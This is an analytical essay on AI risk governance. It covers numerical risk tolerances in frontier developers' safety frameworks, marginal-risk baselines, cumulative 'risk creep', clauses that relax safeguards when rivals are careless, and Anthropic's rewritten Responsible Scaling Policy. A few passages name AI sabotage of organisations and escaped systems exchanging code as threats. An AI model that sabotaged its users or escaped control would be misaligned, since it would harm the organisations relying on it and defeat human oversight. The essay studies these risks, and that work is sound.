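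The companies' own policies are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' safety frameworks in December 2025. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance. Meta got 22 per cent, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13, and almost all the others were below 10. Some companies did state a severity. xAI named more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and OpenAI named thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither gave the highest probability of such an event that it would accept, so a reader cannot tell whether xAI would accept a 1 in 100 chance or only 1 in a million.

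These scores should be read with some caution, because Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and several people worked on both papers. A company that rejects numerical tolerances on principle would score badly however carefully it makes decisions. Stelling and colleagues also scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do. But the finding that no company had combined a probability with a severity does not depend on the scoring.

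Practice had not changed much by September 2026, when *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) described company thresholds as still largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Its example is "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which identifies the right danger but doesn't specify how much help counts as meaningful.

A newer proposal tries to derive common limits for all developers from expected harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses $1 billion as a benchmark for cyberattacks, because laws in California and New York define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The paper estimates how much extra harm attackers would do each year with a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. To keep this harm below $1 billion, the developer would have to reduce attackers' effective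 access to about 1.5 per cent of what they would have if any customer could use the model. This implies that public access would lead to about $67 billion a year in extra harm. Anterola and colleagues stress that many of their inputs are illustrative guesses, and that the laws' $1 billion refers to a single incident while their total covers a year of attacks.

They tried to start from expected harm, but they based their proposed limit for cyberattacks on a model's capabilities instead of this sum. Their lowest threshold applies when a model can complete every step of a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network at least some of the time. No model had managed this before 2026, when GPT-5.5 did it in two attempts out of ten and Mythos Preview in six out of ten. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number, so they set no threshold.

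### One in 10,000 of what?

Suppose a regulator nevertheless adopts a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. If this applies to each model, and 30 models are in service with risks exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is:

in one year: 1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰ = 0.3 per cent

in ten years: 1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰ = 3 per cent

Every developer has complied throughout. The same number allows much less risk if it applies to something larger:

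| The limit of 1 in 10,000 a year applies to | Total chance in one year | Total chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 30 models | 0.3% | 3% |
| Each of 10 companies | 0.1% | 1% |
| All AI in the world | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The calculation treats the models' risks as independent. If all 30 shared a flaw and would fail in the same event, the total annual risk could be as low as 0.01 per cent. But systems built on different models can also interact, and together they might cause a catastrophe that testing each model alone would not reveal.

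As with the early reactor targets, the number also means little until somebody defines the event it applies to.

Koessler and colleagues list other things that a limit has to specify. A limit on harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The limit probably has to cover harm anywhere in the world, since companies sell their services globally. It also has to specify which effects count, for example whether to include job losses caused by AI as well as criminal attacks that use it. For dangers that existed before AI, the limit usually applies to the risk that AI adds, which has to be measured against a baseline.

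Regulators have had to add up separate risks before. American rocket launches once had separate risk limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, roughly their sum. By contrast, Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers' frameworks mostly judge each risk separately and often do not explain how to combine them. It is also unsettled whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable, or whether a developer may offset it by reducing another.

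Campos and colleagues define a tolerance as the total risk from AI that society will accept, and treat it as a budget that developers share. This solves the adding-up problem, but somebody has to divide the budget. If the world's budget is 1 in 10,000 and there are 30 models, an equal share is 1 in 300,000. Suppose one model speeds up medical research and has a risk of 1 in 100,000, while the other 29 are ordinary chatbots with a risk of 1 in 400,000 each. The combined risk is about 0.8 in 10,000, which is within the budget, but equal shares would rule out the medical model. To allow it, the regulator has to judge that its benefits justify a larger share. Campos and colleagues accept that benefits should influence the division.

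### The alternatives behind the number

A model's risk depends on how the developer releases it, as Fischhoff and colleagues would have expected. A regulator therefore has no single level of risk to compare with a limit. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model might be unacceptable if anyone can use it, and acceptable if the developer restricts it to vetted customers or its own staff.

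Suppose a public release has a risk of 0.9 in 10,000, and a release to vetted customers has a risk of 0.2 in 10,000 and nearly all the same benefits. Both meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, so a developer who considers only the limit could choose the public release, even though the vetted release is better.

A limit can also become outdated. Koessler and colleagues call limits on risk future-proof because they do not prescribe particular safeguards. But a cheap new safeguard could still make an AI limit too loose, just as design M made the limit of two expected deaths per plant too loose.

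The numerical limit also depends on whose benefits the regulator counted. Koessler and colleagues say that benefits should always count in setting a limit, even if nobody may appeal to them later when applying it. They describe how maritime regulators estimated aviation's benefit to society per death, using airlines' revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied that ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery. It also does not show who benefits. If one country gets half the benefits of a model but has only a twentieth of the people at risk, a limit that suits its own citizens may be much too loose for everyone else.

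Risk limits from other industries cannot replace this work, because they vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues found limits ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

### When a model exceeds the limit

Under the European code, a developer whose model poses an unacceptable risk must make the risk acceptable before proceeding. It may have to withhold, restrict or recall the model, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Few companies have promised as much in their own policies. Stelling and colleagues scored no company above 50 per cent on its commitment to stop. OpenAI had committed to halting development at its "Critical" threshold but had not addressed withdrawing a model already in use. xAI said only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

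Stopping is an option with its own consequences. Withdrawing a model that hospitals rely on may harm patients, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have already copied to their own computers. A limit is therefore easier to apply before release than after.

Total risk can exceed a limit without any single company being responsible. If 30 models together reach the limit and another company finishes a thirty-first, the regulator could refuse the new model, make every company reduce its risk a little, or retire the model that does the least good for its risk. Unless the rule settles this in advance, the limit will favour whoever released first.

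### Unstated limits

Defenders of numerical tolerances reply that companies already apply limits without stating them. A developer that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, and Campos and colleagues complain that most outsiders cannot work out what that level is. Koessler and colleagues add that the discussion should start early because choosing a number is difficult and companies are making these judgements anyway.

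The first part of this reply is too strong. A release shows only that the company preferred it to the alternatives, just as the family on the flood plain preferred their house. The company's managers may therefore have no fixed limit to disclose.

The rest of the reply is still valid. The company did accept some risk on other people's behalf, and without a figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether it accepted more this year than last. Stelling and colleagues argue that stating a tolerance explicitly makes any weakening of it visible.

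Outsiders can check a numerical limit against a developer's other claims, but not against experience. To be 95 per cent confident that models have a risk below 1 in 10,000 a year, they would need about 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe, or 1,000 years with 30 models in service. But suppose a developer sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, and its own assessment puts the chance of terrorists getting past the safeguards at 1 in 100 each year, and the chance that they then cause a catastrophe at 1 in 20. These figures imply a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year, five times the limit. Either the assessment is wrong or the developer should not release the model. If the developer had written "acceptable levels" instead of a number, nobody could have found the contradiction.

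### Where a number helps

A number works well as a trigger for review because it does not have to be exactly right. If an estimate above 1 in 10,000 leads to more tests and a decision by someone outside the company, an estimate that is three times too high wastes some time and money. An estimate that is too low is more dangerous, so the trigger should be set well below the risk that would worry people.

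A numerical limit can also serve as a shared budget, which would show how much each new model adds to a total that no single developer is responsible for. This requires an authority over all developers. Anterola and colleagues note that no authority yet enforces a common limit, and that California penalises companies only for breaking their own frameworks.

A numerical limit rules out options most reliably when the estimated risk is far above it. If a release has an estimated risk of 1 in 50 and the limit is 1 in 10,000, the true risk would exceed the limit even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, so a regulator can rule the release out with some confidence. An estimate of 0.9 in 10,000 is much less informative, because the true risk would be above the limit if the estimate were only slightly too low.

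A numerical limit is not enough to decide whether to release a model, and companies should not treat it as an allowance to use up. It also does not measure how much risk society accepts, because that depends on the alternatives available. Two companies that both promise 1 in 10,000 may be promising very different things if one applies the limit to each model and the other to everything it runs. A developer that reports a risk of 0.9 in 10,000 has shown at most that the limit does not rule out its release. It still has to explain why it did not release only to vetted customers, at a risk of 0.2 in 10,000.

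## Measuring AI risk against a baseline

People tried to make biological weapons long before there were chatbots, and some would keep trying if every AI company closed. A limit on the risk of a biological attack therefore usually applies to marginal risk, the part that a particular action adds:

marginal risk = risk with the action − risk without it

Koessler and colleagues advise stating the result as an absolute amount rather than a proportion, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

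Marginal risk is generally easier to estimate than total risk, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. A developer can give some novices a model and others only a search engine, and compare how well they do on a laboratory task. This doesn't require knowing how many terrorists there are, but the developer still has to decide what to assume about the world without the model.

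### One model, four baselines

Suppose a company has built a model that is very good at biology. It can release the model with safeguards that block most dangerous requests, or without them. Its policy permits a release that adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands of people. The company could measure the addition against a world with:

- no modern AI
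- AI as it was on a fixed date, such as the end of 2023
- the models people can use now
- those models and the ones the company expects its rivals to release soon

With invented figures, the results might be:

| Baseline | Yearly risk without the new model | Added by release with safeguards | Added by release without safeguards | What the policy permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 0.5% | 0.3 points | 1.0 points | Neither |
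| AI at the end of 2023 | 0.7% | 0.15 points | 0.8 points | Only with safeguards |
| Models now available | 1.4% | 0.1 points | 0.3 points | Only with safeguards |
| Rivals' expected models too | 2.0% | 0.05 points | 0.1 points | Either |

The model and the 0.2-point limit are the same in every row. The additions get smaller because each successive baseline includes more AI that an attacker could use instead. A company that chose its baseline after seeing these results could justify any of the three verdicts.

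Real policies also use different baselines. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and European law, uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for judging whether a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats. ChatGPT had not been released by then, so the baseline includes almost no modern AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reported in 2025 that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model, before accounting for safeguards. GPT-4 was on sale by the end of 2023, so a baseline from that date includes the help it gives.

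OpenAI's document also sets no date for its baseline. Its lowest tier for cyberattacks includes models whose help is equivalent to "publicly available resources". If those resources include other AI models, the baseline rises whenever somebody publishes a better model.

Counting models that rivals have not released yet is even riskier. The rivals may release them late or add good safeguards, and the forecast can also help cause the releases it predicts. For example, suppose two companies have equally dangerous models. Either model, released alone without safeguards, would add 0.3 points and fail the test. But a second such model would add only 0.15 points, and each company counts its own as the second because it expects the other to go ahead. Both models therefore pass, although together they add 0.45 points. Koessler and colleagues warned that if companies count their competitors' expected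 systems, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

### The case for a moving baseline

A company deciding whether to release a model cannot remove the models that are already available. If those are equally capable, withholding its own prevents only the additional harm that model would do. In the table, withholding the unprotected model reduces risk by 0.3 points, while comparing its release with a world without modern AI gives a difference of 1.0. If the model would also help researchers develop vaccines, a company that relied on the larger figure might give up a large benefit for a small gain in safety.

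The argument is strongest for protection against theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is no better than one anybody can download.

The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed baseline could handicap careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, cheaper laboratory equipment may raise the risk of a biological attack above its 2023 level even if nobody releases another model.

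Unlike a single company, a government can restrict all companies' models together, so it needs to compare the risk with all of them to the risk without them. Current models may therefore be the right baseline for one company's decision but not for a regulator's. In both cases, the baseline should be an alternative that the decision maker could bring about.

### What developers' policies allow

If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, a clause in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets it adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability. OpenAI must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that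 they are more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause attracted criticism when OpenAI published it.

The requirement to remain more protective than the other developer still allows a company to weaken its safeguards considerably. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 20 per cent, OpenAI could drop to 25 per cent and still meet it. The condition about overall risk therefore has to provide most of the restraint, and Williams and colleagues point out that a company would need to establish what counts as a "meaningful" increase. The duty to announce the change is more useful, because outsiders would at least know that the standard had fallen.

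Rivals' models can also influence OpenAI's decisions without this clause. Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group should consider the baseline risk from other developers' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The special conditions apply only when OpenAI formally adjusts its requirements, so a rival's risky model could make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient without triggering those conditions.

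OpenAI is revising the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the decision to that breach and to signs that the company's Astra model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes new monitoring, alignment and security measures but does not mention the clause about rivals. The framework's thresholds were still in use on 3 September, when OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classified the released model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies alongside the framework being revised, has no comparable clause in its rules for assessing and reducing risk.

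Williams and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of thirteen organisations in October 2025. At least six, those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. xAI had a framework but was not on this list. Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which it has since changed, had a clause similar to OpenAI's.

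Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company removed that provision in September 2025, but the new version still let it adjust a model's security if the model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

Meta's February 2025 framework includes a baseline comparison in its definition of the "critical" threshold, which a model reaches only if a specified catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither is critical, because an attacker who lost access to one could use the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

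Safeguards cost enough for these provisions to matter commercially. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company whose rivals don't use such monitoring has a financial reason to conclude that the baseline has moved.

### How much one more model adds

The case for relaxing safeguards depends on a second unprotected model adding little risk. For biological weapons and other deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues give conditions under which it would add none. Attackers would have to know about the rival's unprotected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The brief calls the first two assumptions questionable and the third unlikely. It does not measure how much lack of knowledge, difficulty switching, or combined use would matter, but these effects are plausible. For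 example, an attacker who uses a famous chatbot may never have heard of an obscure model that answers dangerous questions, and would no longer need to find it if the famous one stopped refusing.

Accidents depend even less on what rivals have done. Suppose that without safeguards, one user in a million dies each year after following a model's medical advice. A careless company with 10 million users causes ten deaths a year. If a company with 200 million users also drops its safeguards, it causes 200 more a year, the same number it would have caused if the first company had been careful.

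The same is true of losing control of an AI system, because each extra model that might escape raises the total risk. Williams and colleagues add that escaped systems might make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

A company also has to find out what its rival has released. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model definitely needed them. Judging another company's model is harder, since a competitor may exaggerate the model's abilities or keep its safeguards secret. Anthropic responded to uncertainty about its own model by adding protection, but a company that overestimates a rival's model or underestimates its safeguards may reduce its own protection without good reason.

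Williams and colleagues accept that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but they object to using competitors as the baseline. They say this should not become accepted best practice without much more analysis and public discussion. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### Twenty small increases

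Even perfectly accurate estimates would not solve the problem of accumulation. Suppose companies release 20 models one after another, and each adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. The test compares each model with those already available and permits an increase of up to 0.2 points. Every model passes, and the total increase is:

20 × 0.1 = 2 percentage points

If the risk was 0.5 per cent at the start, it is now 2.5 per cent, five times as high. Nobody broke the rule or made a mistake. If the companies had compared each model with the world before the series began, the same test would have stopped the third release, when the total increase reached 0.3 points.

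A company could exploit this. A single model that adds 0.4 points would fail, but four successive versions that add 0.1 each would pass, much as the chemical works passed when its owner assessed the parts separately.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, separates a "pre-AI" baseline, which has no modern AI or only the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. With a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe enough while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem "risk creep", and the paper makes it the main objection to moving baselines.

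The drift example assumes that the increases simply add up, but real risks may not. A later model might strengthen defences and lower the total, or two models together might raise risk by more than the sum of their separate effects.

Marginal risk can also hide a danger that already exists. Replies to *Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, debated how much of the total risk one developer adds. If there are three developers, each might seem responsible for roughly a third. One commenter disagreed, and proposed three developers with independent risks of 80 per cent each. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then:

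with all three: 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2 per cent

with only two: 1 − 0.2² = 96 per cent

Each developer adds only 3.2 percentage points to the risk from the other two. These marginal risks sum to 9.6 points, although the three developers together make a catastrophe almost certain. If each developer posed a 1 per cent risk, the marginal risks would sum to nearly the total risk. Marginal risk is therefore least informative when several developers are all very dangerous.

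Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, so its marginal contribution was zero. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

### Reporting both baselines and capping the total

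The ICML paper asks developers to specify whether they use a pre-AI or post-AI baseline and to disclose more about what drives the risk. Developers could also report the risk against both baselines. For the twentieth model in the example, a company would state that the model adds 0.1 points to the risk from current models and that AI has added 2 points since the series began. The first figure would help the company decide whether to release the model, and a government could see from the second that the total had become a problem. Reporting both also makes it harder for a company to change baselines unnoticed.

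But reporting does not stop the increase, so a regulator could combine the moving test with a cap on the total, measured from a fixed date. With a cap of 1 point, ten of the 20 models would pass and the eleventh would not. Dividing a shared limit would raise the usual difficulties, but someone would have to decide whether further increases were worth their benefits, which the moving test alone never requires.

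The Frontier Model Forum mentions a milder fix, in which developers would commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current industry standard and share enough information for others to know what that standard is. This would stop a company from becoming the worst performer, but the standard could still fall if several companies weakened their safeguards together. By contrast, European transport regulators use a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Each improvement therefore raises the requirement for the next system. An AI regulator could likewise use the best existing safeguards as the standard and disregard rivals with weaker ones.

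A cap or a rising standard mostly governs future releases. If the total risk is already too high because people have downloaded dangerous models, blocking the next release will not lower it. The ICML paper therefore also recommends that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. For biological weapons, that could mean paying for better screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would make an attack harder whichever model the attacker used.

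## Whether competitors' conduct can make a risk acceptable

A developer can also use its rivals' conduct to defend building dangerous AI at all. It can argue that careless companies will build it anyway, so a careful company that stopped would lose its influence and leave the public no safer. The developer may therefore accept a risk that it would refuse if it were the only one. Anthropic adopted a version of this argument in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it had first published in 2023.

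### What Anthropic changed

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this promise always had an exception. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if another company had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also have pressed the US government to act.

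Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the promise. Anthropic explained that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

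The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic sets out both for each threshold. Three of them are:

| What AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present safeguards or better ones | Make a strong argument that such people will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
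| Sabotage organisations that rely on it heavily | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour and on how it monitors them | Make a strong argument that AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Research better security, monitor its own AI development closely, test its models and publish risk reports | Make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |

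Anthropic expects to meet the first two recommendations but guarantees neither. The third would probably require security good enough to stop a government from stealing the model, and Anthropic says only that it expects to lead the industry in security. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and its chair Max Tegmark condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

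### Two developers

Suppose two companies are building advanced AI. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent if both are careful, 4 per cent if only one is, and 5 per cent if neither is. A company with a careless rival can remove only one percentage point of risk by being careful, but the two together can remove four.

Care also costs money and time. Suppose each company considers that cost as bad as 1.5 points of risk. Adding the cost to the risk gives the burden of each choice for one company:

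| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 |
| Company is careless | 4 | 5 |

A company that is sure its rival will be careless should be careless too, and the acceptable risk in its decision is 5 per cent. A government that can bind both companies can require both to be careful. Even if it counts the cost to both, the burden is then 4 (1 + 3), compared with 5 if it leaves them alone, so the acceptable risk in its decision is 1 per cent. The company and the government agree about every probability and every cost, and differ only in their options.

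If the catastrophe would kill a million people, even a one-percentage-point increase in its probability matters. A company that causes that increase by dropping its precautions because its rival has none adds 10,000 expected deaths.

Anthropic goes further than the example, arguing that a pause by one careful company might increase the risk. If a careless rival took the lead and the chance of catastrophe rose to 6 per cent, pausing would be worse than doing nothing. This is a good reason not to promise a pause in all circumstances, but it doesn't justify skipping precautions that a company can take without falling behind, such as restricting its most dangerous model to vetted customers.

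The company cannot be sure what its rival will do, so it has to estimate the chance, q, that the rival will be careful. Care then removes, on average:

3q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 2q points

This is more than 1.5 when q is above 25 per cent, so a company should be careful if it puts q at 30 per cent but not if it puts q at 20 per cent. An outsider could hardly prove that the 20 per cent estimate was unreasonable, and a company that wants to press ahead has a motive to believe that estimate. If both companies estimate 20 per cent, both will be careless, and each will think events have confirmed its forecast.

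The formula also assumes that the company has no influence over its rival. If the company's care raised the rival's chance of being careful from 20 to 40 per cent, the risk would fall from 4.8 to 2.8 per cent, and care would become worthwhile.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic makes commitments that depend on its competitors. Two of them apply once it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Under a third commitment, if a competitor has a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could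 adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it, but will not necessarily delay to do so.

In the example, the second commitment is the right response to a careful rival, since 2.5 is better than 4. But if both companies made it, each might wait for strong evidence that the other was being careful, and the risk would stay at 5 per cent. If each instead promised to be careful until it had strong evidence that the other was not, the risk would be 1 per cent. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic has moved in the wrong direction between these two commitments. Under its old policy, it started with strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not follow, but now it starts with weaker ones and raises them if others do.

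The word "all" also makes the second commitment hard to trigger. If each of five competitors has an independent 80 per cent chance of being careful, the chance that all five are careful is only 33 per cent. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) made clear that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but this does not assure a rival that it will.

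### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, defends the change as an improvement, not a regrettable necessity. He never thought one company should commit to stopping while others continued. He saw the purpose of a policy as to make a company work hard on safeguards, to try out measures that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks.

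He thinks the old promise had begun to distort Anthropic's judgement. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have had to provide security against state-backed thieves, which he thought it could not do in time without something close to a pause. Staff were therefore under great pressure to conclude that no model had crossed one. He does not believe they gave in, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

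Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large experiment, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused during such uncertainty might look alarmist, and some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity. For this reason he rejects the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by being careless whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both be careful.

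Whether the comparison fits depends on how much a company loses by being careful. In the two-company example, it would fit if each company lost 3.5 points. With a loss of 1.5 points, each company wants to be careful as long as the other is, and the obstacle is a lack of trust. Karnofsky may be right that some real competitors would be careless in any case. But if others are only waiting for assurance, a leading company's public promise is valuable because it raises their estimate of q, and withdrawing the promise lowers that estimate.

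### The critics' replies

Many critics were angry that Anthropic had broken its word. Some said its employees had repeatedly told them that the policy bound the company, and others said people had chosen careers because of it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. He answers that a company should be able to correct a bad policy, and that it was better to do so openly and early than to wait until the promise became hard to keep. This is fair on the policy's merits, but a promise that a company revises when it expects it to be hard to keep cannot reassure anyone about what the company will do under pressure. Williams and Freund add that other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken their own without publishing as much in return.

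Critics also objected to dividing developers into careful and careless ones. A company is careful because of what it does, so if it keeps up with a careless rival by moving just as fast, it becomes harder to call careful, and the case for letting it continue weakens. The people who forecast what rivals will do also stand to gain a great deal of money if the company continues.

The pressure on risk assessments is a real problem, but Anthropic could instead have dealt with it by keeping the promised consequence and letting someone with no stake in the answer decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky considers outside review promising but untested, and says that suitable reviewers are hard to find. Those were reasons to delay outside review, and perhaps to delay dropping the promise as well.

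Williams and Freund describe three options Anthropic had. It could keep the promise and pause when necessary, keep the promise but use the exception, or drop the promise while explaining why and publishing more about its risks. They prefer the third, because using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They first reacted negatively to the new policy, and came to view it more favourably mainly because of the promised risk reports and safety goals.

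Several critics thought this kind of list left out an option. Anthropic could have carried on while saying loudly that nobody should, and that it would stop if the others did. It would not have had to fall behind to do this. Karnofsky regretted that governments had so little interest in strict regulation, but treated this as a fact the company had to adapt to. The critics replied that politicians' interest depends partly on what the leading companies tell them. Williams and Freund make the point more mildly, arguing that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic's own reasoning calls for it to push harder for regulation than it had.

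Anthropic has since taken up part of this option. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the improvement of its models, but not to stop it. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed within hours, but suspects that the call mainly protects the companies already in front. Anthropic's draft bill also leaked, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than no law at all because it would have overridden so much state legislation. Public support for slowing down therefore only partly answers the critics, who would also want to know what rules the company is asking for.

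In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern it. This is a good argument against accepting a forecast of doom, and an equally good one against accepting forecasts that competitors will be careless.

### Risks and benefits in the risk reports

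Anthropic now has to explain in each risk report whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it thinks that AI like its own poses a high risk across the industry, and defends going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must both approve the report.

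These conditions are useful because they make it harder to invoke competitors quietly, but they set no limit on how large a risk the comparison could excuse. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when it adds little to the risk others impose.

Anthropic did not need the argument from competitors in its first report, from February 2026, because it rated every risk it examined as low. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, it thought the rating would hold even if all developers had similar models and practices. It then concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because staying among the leading developers let it direct AI towards uses such as medical research, make safety methods cheap enough for others to copy, and tell governments what the newest models could do.

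The company rightly tried to count only benefits beyond those the industry would provide anyway. Anyone who subtracts the harm that rivals would do regardless must also subtract the good they would do. If a competitor would soon release an equally dangerous model, that model would probably help medical researchers about as much too.

But the test has no figures, and it mainly compares Anthropic's present course with no longer being a leading developer. Jones's first model had the same weakness, because it compared building AI only with never building it. Anthropic could also have considered releasing models more slowly, or offering the most capable ones only to vetted customers while it continued its research. It might still provide some of the benefits it lists, such as advice to governments, on a somewhat slower schedule.

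Anthropic also admitted that it may be speeding up other developers, who can copy its methods, train on its models' answers or raise money more easily because of its success. It did not know whether the overall effect made the world safer or more dangerous. If a company helps its competitors advance, it cannot assume that all of the danger they pose would have existed without it.

The result also depends on the accuracy of the risk ratings, one of which METR had questioned. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic downgraded another in August because of the gap in its classifiers. ai.rud.is notes that no rating rose above "low", so the correction need not have changed the overall conclusion. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the August report's coverage of both absolute and marginal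 risk. According to the investment platform Webull, Anthropic again found that its models passed the test.

### "Someone else would do it"

A getaway driver is guilty of robbery even if the gang could easily have hired another driver. Most people would judge moral blame the same way. If it were an excuse that someone else would have done the same, the owners of the asbestos mines could have used it, and two careless companies that each pointed to the other could cause a disaster for which neither was responsible.

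The excuse is stronger when the person who stays improves the outcome. A prison doctor may work for a cruel governor because a replacement would neglect the prisoners. We would not usually blame the doctor for staying, as long as the prisoners do get better care. The best version of Anthropic's case is similar, and depends on the company being more careful than whoever would take its place. Outsiders can partly check this by comparing safeguards. The case weakens each time the company relaxes a precaution to keep up with competitors.

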